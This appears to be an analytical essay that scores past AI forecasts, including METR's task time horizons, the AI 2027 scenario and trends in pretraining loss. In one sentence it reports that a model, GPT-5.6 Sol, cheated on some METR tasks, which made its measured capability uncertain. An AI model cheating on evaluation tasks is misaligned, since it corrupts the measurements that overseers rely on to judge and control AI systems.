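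Metaculus has an older question about when "weakly general" AI will arrive. A single system must pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. These criteria are precise, but a forecaster who expects AI to do most office work soon could reasonably give a late date, because few labs still train their main systems on Atari games. A later date on this question therefore doesn't always mean the forecaster is more skeptical of AI.

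### Which way the errors went

Forecasts made in 2022 of benchmark scores two or three years ahead were too low. Forecasts made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year had no consistent bias, though the two large misses were both underestimates. Researchers' longer-range forecasts about mathematics were far too cautious.

There is less evidence on real-world use, because most of these questions were about what AI could do. In 2016, researchers expected AI to be able to drive a truck by about 2027 and work in a shop by about 2031. By 2023 they had moved both of those dates and the date for surgery later, and the date for automating AI research earlier. This fits the general pattern of quick progress on computer-based tasks and slow progress on physical ones.

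The only economic forecast scored here is for AI companies' revenue, which was almost twice the median forecast. Revenue is a poor guide to wages, jobs or growth, and it can come from customers who are still experimenting. The tournament's questions on labour-force participation and the software industry's share of the American economy may help when they resolve in 2030.

### Caution, expertise or bad luck

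Superforecasters are trained to start from base rates and expect little change, which may help explain why their tournament forecasts differed from the experts', but not why the experts also underestimated AI. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both AI and climate technology, which made them more wrong about AI and less wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Base rates could even have helped if forecasters had asked how quickly scores on earlier AI tests had climbed instead of how often a remarkable event happens in a given year.

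Another explanation is that too few of the forecasters knew AI well. Domain experts gave the AI results two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did, so knowledge probably helped. But the people who put the Putnam milestone in 2050 were all machine-learning researchers, so it was not enough. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast no better than those who expected it later.

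The most serious objection is that a few surprises in one fast period can't show that anyone is badly calibrated. We can test this roughly if each figure in the tournament table is the probability a group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. A calibrated forecaster's figures would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so the average over four independent questions would be 9.7 percent or less about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6 percent or less about once in 25.

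But the questions were not independent. The same few language models set the records on all three benchmarks, and their successors won the olympiad medal. If the four results were one surprise, the superforecasters' forecasts implied about a one in ten chance of it, and the experts' about one in four. The truth lies somewhere between four independent surprises and one, probably nearer one. The objection therefore defends the experts well and the superforecasters less well. The institute also singled out AI because the results were surprising, and the same participants did respectably over all 38 questions.

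Forecasts from other periods add a little evidence. The 2016 researchers also underestimated how well AI would do at mathematics, and the 2025 forecasters underestimated revenue, so the tournament's forecasters were not the only ones who forecast too little. But most of those surprises came within the same few years and probably share a cause. The benchmark forecasts for 2025 suggest that people who had seen the acceleration adjusted to it fairly well.

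The next real test will come in 2030, when the groups can be scored on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and domain experts at 9 percent. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, which are both very poor and only modestly different. Logarithmic scoring would separate the groups more clearly, with penalties of 4.6 and 2.4.

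## Trend lines and scenarios for AI, scored

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, so trend lines are worth testing separately. The best-known trend line in AI comes from METR, a research group that measures the length of the software tasks AI can finish.

### How METR times a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure of how long a task AI models can complete. METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their times as each task's length, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. AI models then try each task several times, and a program checks the results.

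METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50 percent, so METR calls h the model's 50 percent time horizon. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has a 67 percent chance on a 30-minute task and a 33 percent chance on a two-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes.

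A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. The AI usually works several times faster. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks around that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the problem, so an expert who knew the code would be faster.

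Kwa and colleagues found that the length of tasks AI could complete 50 percent of the time, measured by how long they take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. If the trend held, they wrote, within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that AI reaches 80 percent success on a task two doublings after it reaches 50 percent, or 14 months later at the seven-month pace.

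### Extrapolations from 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour. Doubling every seven months, the rate in the long record, would have given 3.3 hours a year later. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, entirely above that forecast. Doubling every four months, the rate in the recent data, would have given 8 hours, which is closer to METR's estimate.

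On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called this forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already covered half the predicted distance.

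Some forecasters thought the speed-up would be temporary. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued in 2025 that companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, and that once it caught up with the rest of training, progress would end up less than a year ahead of the old trend. Opus 4.6 was about 13 months ahead of that trend if its time horizon was 12 hours, but only about five months ahead if it was 5.3 hours, so this measurement alone can't settle the argument.

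The trend also depends on the starting point. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-measured 14 models on a larger set of tasks and gave three doubling times. The last column uses each doubling time to project forward from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours.

| Data used | Doubling time | Implied horizon in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours |
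| Since 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours |

The forecasts already differ by a factor of almost five one year ahead. As with the cost forecasts for solar panels, a long record gives a steadier estimate, but a short one reflects a change sooner.

### Where the tasks run out

METR's larger set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that only four in five such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. No task takes more than 30 hours, so the set can hardly distinguish a model with a 40-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon.

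According to the analysis, if Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. It failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length, so mistakes on easy tasks made the model look better on hard ones. The shallower curve also lowers the 80 percent horizon. Commenters on *METR time horizons* noticed that the two horizons had stopped moving together and called it a big trend break, but it may be partly an artifact of the curve fit.

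Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, and a rough correction for noise in the task lengths cuts recent horizons by about 30 percent. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Most of these changes lower the estimate, but they are small compared with the published interval. Opus 4.6 was therefore probably well ahead of the old trend, though 12 hours is only a rough estimate.

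In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it did not give a firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the model's horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are dropped, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The 11-hour figure is well below Cotra's median of 24 hours, while the 71-hour figure is above her 80th percentile.

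Dropping the unreliable measurements tends to make the fitted line too low at the end, where an extrapolation starts. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to tasks of a working week, month and year, follows METR's rule and leaves out every model with a measured horizon above 16 hours. If two models both have a true horizon of 15 hours, but noise gives them measured horizons of 11 and 20 hours, the rule keeps only the 11-hour measurement.

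METR's next revision added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on tasks where success needs judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

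### Forecasts from computing power

Before METR's trend line existed, the most influential AI forecasts started from computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its biological comparisons ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, roughly 10^24 operations, to all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, roughly 10^41. Cotra weighted the comparisons, then estimated when someone could afford that much computation as chips became cheaper, algorithms improved and companies spent more.

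Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and raised the chance of its arriving by 2036 from about 15 to about 35 percent. She did this partly because she had lowered the bar to AI that could automate AI research and so quickly bring about the rest of the transformation.

The lowest and highest comparisons are 17 orders of magnitude apart. If affordable computation, after allowing for better algorithms, grows tenfold every two years, that gap amounts to 34 years. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on how Cotra weighted the comparisons, which is a matter of judgement. Nobody can score the date yet, but the method required her to write down her assumptions, so she and her critics could argue about each one and she could change the date when one of them changed.

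### AI 2027, item by item

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027" in April 2025. The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as it automates coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence in the course of 2027. In early 2026 the group graded the part that covered 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the results. These are the main ones:

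| Item | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | — | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Growth in computing power | — | Mostly on pace |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | — | Behind |
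| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The time horizon has two grades because the AI Futures Project's first published graph contained an error. Progress kept pace with a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but was only two-thirds as fast as the graph showed. The grade for the research speed-up is also arguable. After the group wrote the scenario, METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The group then lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025, so a year of real progress only brought AI to about where the scenario had started. In a reply to readers, the group said that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

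The group concluded that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, averaged over categories. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Weighting by category is sensible, but the group chose to do it after seeing the outcomes.

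The group also judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, but these are weaker evidence. It admits that its passage on how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when it was published. Other predictions, such as the one that coding agents would take instructions through office chat programs, count as on pace only if read generously.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* made a similar forecast, extending trends in computing power and algorithms to human-level AI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. The scorecard lists what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to be lenient later.

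### The dates move out, then back

The AI Futures Project used the 65 percent figure to revise its forecast. At that pace, with an allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarizes a post in which they complained that the press had misreported this as a retreat from a confident forecast, when they had never been confident of 2027.

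In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier. On 10 November it published "Q3.5 Timelines Update", whose title says that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all". Everyone who wrote it now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Previously, the earliest of their forecasts had given only even odds of its arrival before 2029. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported that month in "'I was seriously wrong'".

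The AI Futures Project based its update mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. The estimate came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the difference.

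Mowshowitz thinks this is several months ahead of "AI 2027". In that scenario, AI speeds up research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, but METR's doubling reflects all causes, not just AI, so AI's own contribution should be somewhat less than twofold. A fairer reading is that progress is roughly on schedule, which is still a big change from the February grade. Outsiders can't check it well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

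### A trend that broke upwards

Twelve days after the AI Futures Project's update, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of some of its models. Before a company teaches a model to answer questions, it trains it to predict the next piece of text, and pretraining loss measures how well the model does this. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next piece, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced important results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means that the typical probability for the correct next piece rose from 37 to 47 percent between GPT-3.5 and the recent model.

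*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss over time. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes the loss as a shared measure for safety standards. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

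A forecaster who extended the old trend line in January 2026 would have been badly wrong by the autumn. It is much less clear whether the new line will hold. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up this kind of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power in a few months. If gw is right, the jump came from clearing that backlog, and the rate should fall again.

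The data could also be misleading. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into pieces after GPT-4. Larger pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some progress between 2023 and 2025 and make the later fall look more sudden. That change wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 itself, unless OpenAI changed the method again.

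Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and made the same objection to using loss alone. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models anyone can download, capability at a given loss still rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier.

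Progress in loss and in capability even sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In 2026 the loss broke its trend while broad capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the gap, that models differ in how well they use longer answers to work through a problem in steps.

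Google DeepMind's record is evidence against a general acceleration. In October 2026 the lab reported that its internal capability index had risen steadily, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...". People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The steady trend is therefore good evidence about the period up to October but weaker evidence about later months.

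### Updating or overreacting

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, so frequent revision is not a fault in itself. Dates also exaggerate how much a forecaster's view has changed. If Sentinel's dates are the points at which it gives even odds, and the yearly chance is constant, moving from 2031 to 2028 means raising that chance from about 13 percent to about 29 percent. One strong piece of evidence can justify a revision that large.

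One test for overreaction is to add up the squares of all the changes in a forecaster's stated probability, including the last change to 0 or 1 when the answer is known. For a calibrated forecaster, the total should average p(1 − p), where p is the first probability. If a forecaster starts at 20 percent, drops to 10, jumps to 60, and then the event happens, the squared changes are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.16. Their total is 0.42, compared with an expected 0.16.

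That looks excessive, but a calibrated forecaster could still reach such a total up to 38 percent of the time. If the event doesn't happen, the total is 0.62, which a calibrated forecaster could reach up to 26 percent of the time. One question is far too few for a test, which would need dozens on which the same people had published probabilities at regular intervals, and AI forecasters have mostly published dates instead.

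The direction of the changes is a second clue. If forecasters overreact, their large revisions should tend to reverse, and if they react too slowly, their revisions should tend to continue in the same direction. There are too few surveys of AI researchers to show which pattern holds. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, which is one reversal. It may have overreacted to slow progress in 2025 or to METR's assessment in November, or it may not have overreacted to either.

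The stronger criticism is that using a single pace of 65 percent assumes reality will keep moving at the same fraction of the scenario's speed, even though the scenario accelerates as AI speeds up research. The pace in 2025 was weak evidence about whether that feedback would start, and the group did say it would be hard to be confident by the end of 2026.

The November forecast gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so it can be scored soon. A scorer will need a single probability from each author, because if that happens, a 35 percent forecast would have a Brier score of 0.42 and a 65 percent forecast 0.12.

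### How benchmark trends and adoption charts fail

An adoption curve flattens when most people already have the technology, but a benchmark's curve often flattens because the test has run out of hard questions. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called its enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated" less than a month after METR released them. A reader who took that flattening for a plateau in AI would repeat the mistake of early Bass sales forecasts, which wrongly implied that the market was full.

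METR found that an exponential curve fits better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It rejects the logistic curve because early data can't show the ceiling. That is the right decision for a forecast of a year or two, but over ten years the exponential also becomes an assumption, because it has no ceiling.

METR and Gartner both change what their charts measure. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The revision alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Gartner changes its entries and the meaning of its axes. But METR published the old and new figures side by side, with its data and code, so anyone can see how much of the change comes from the new tasks.

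Neither kind of chart shows how capability turns into use. In a study in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code changes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. If a model passes 80 percent of the tests, perhaps 40 percent of its work is good enough to use as it stands. Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also have clear instructions and an automatic check at the end.

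Use can also exceed a forecast while measured capability falls short of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than "AI 2027" had predicted, but SWE-bench scores and the speed-up of AI research were lower than predicted.
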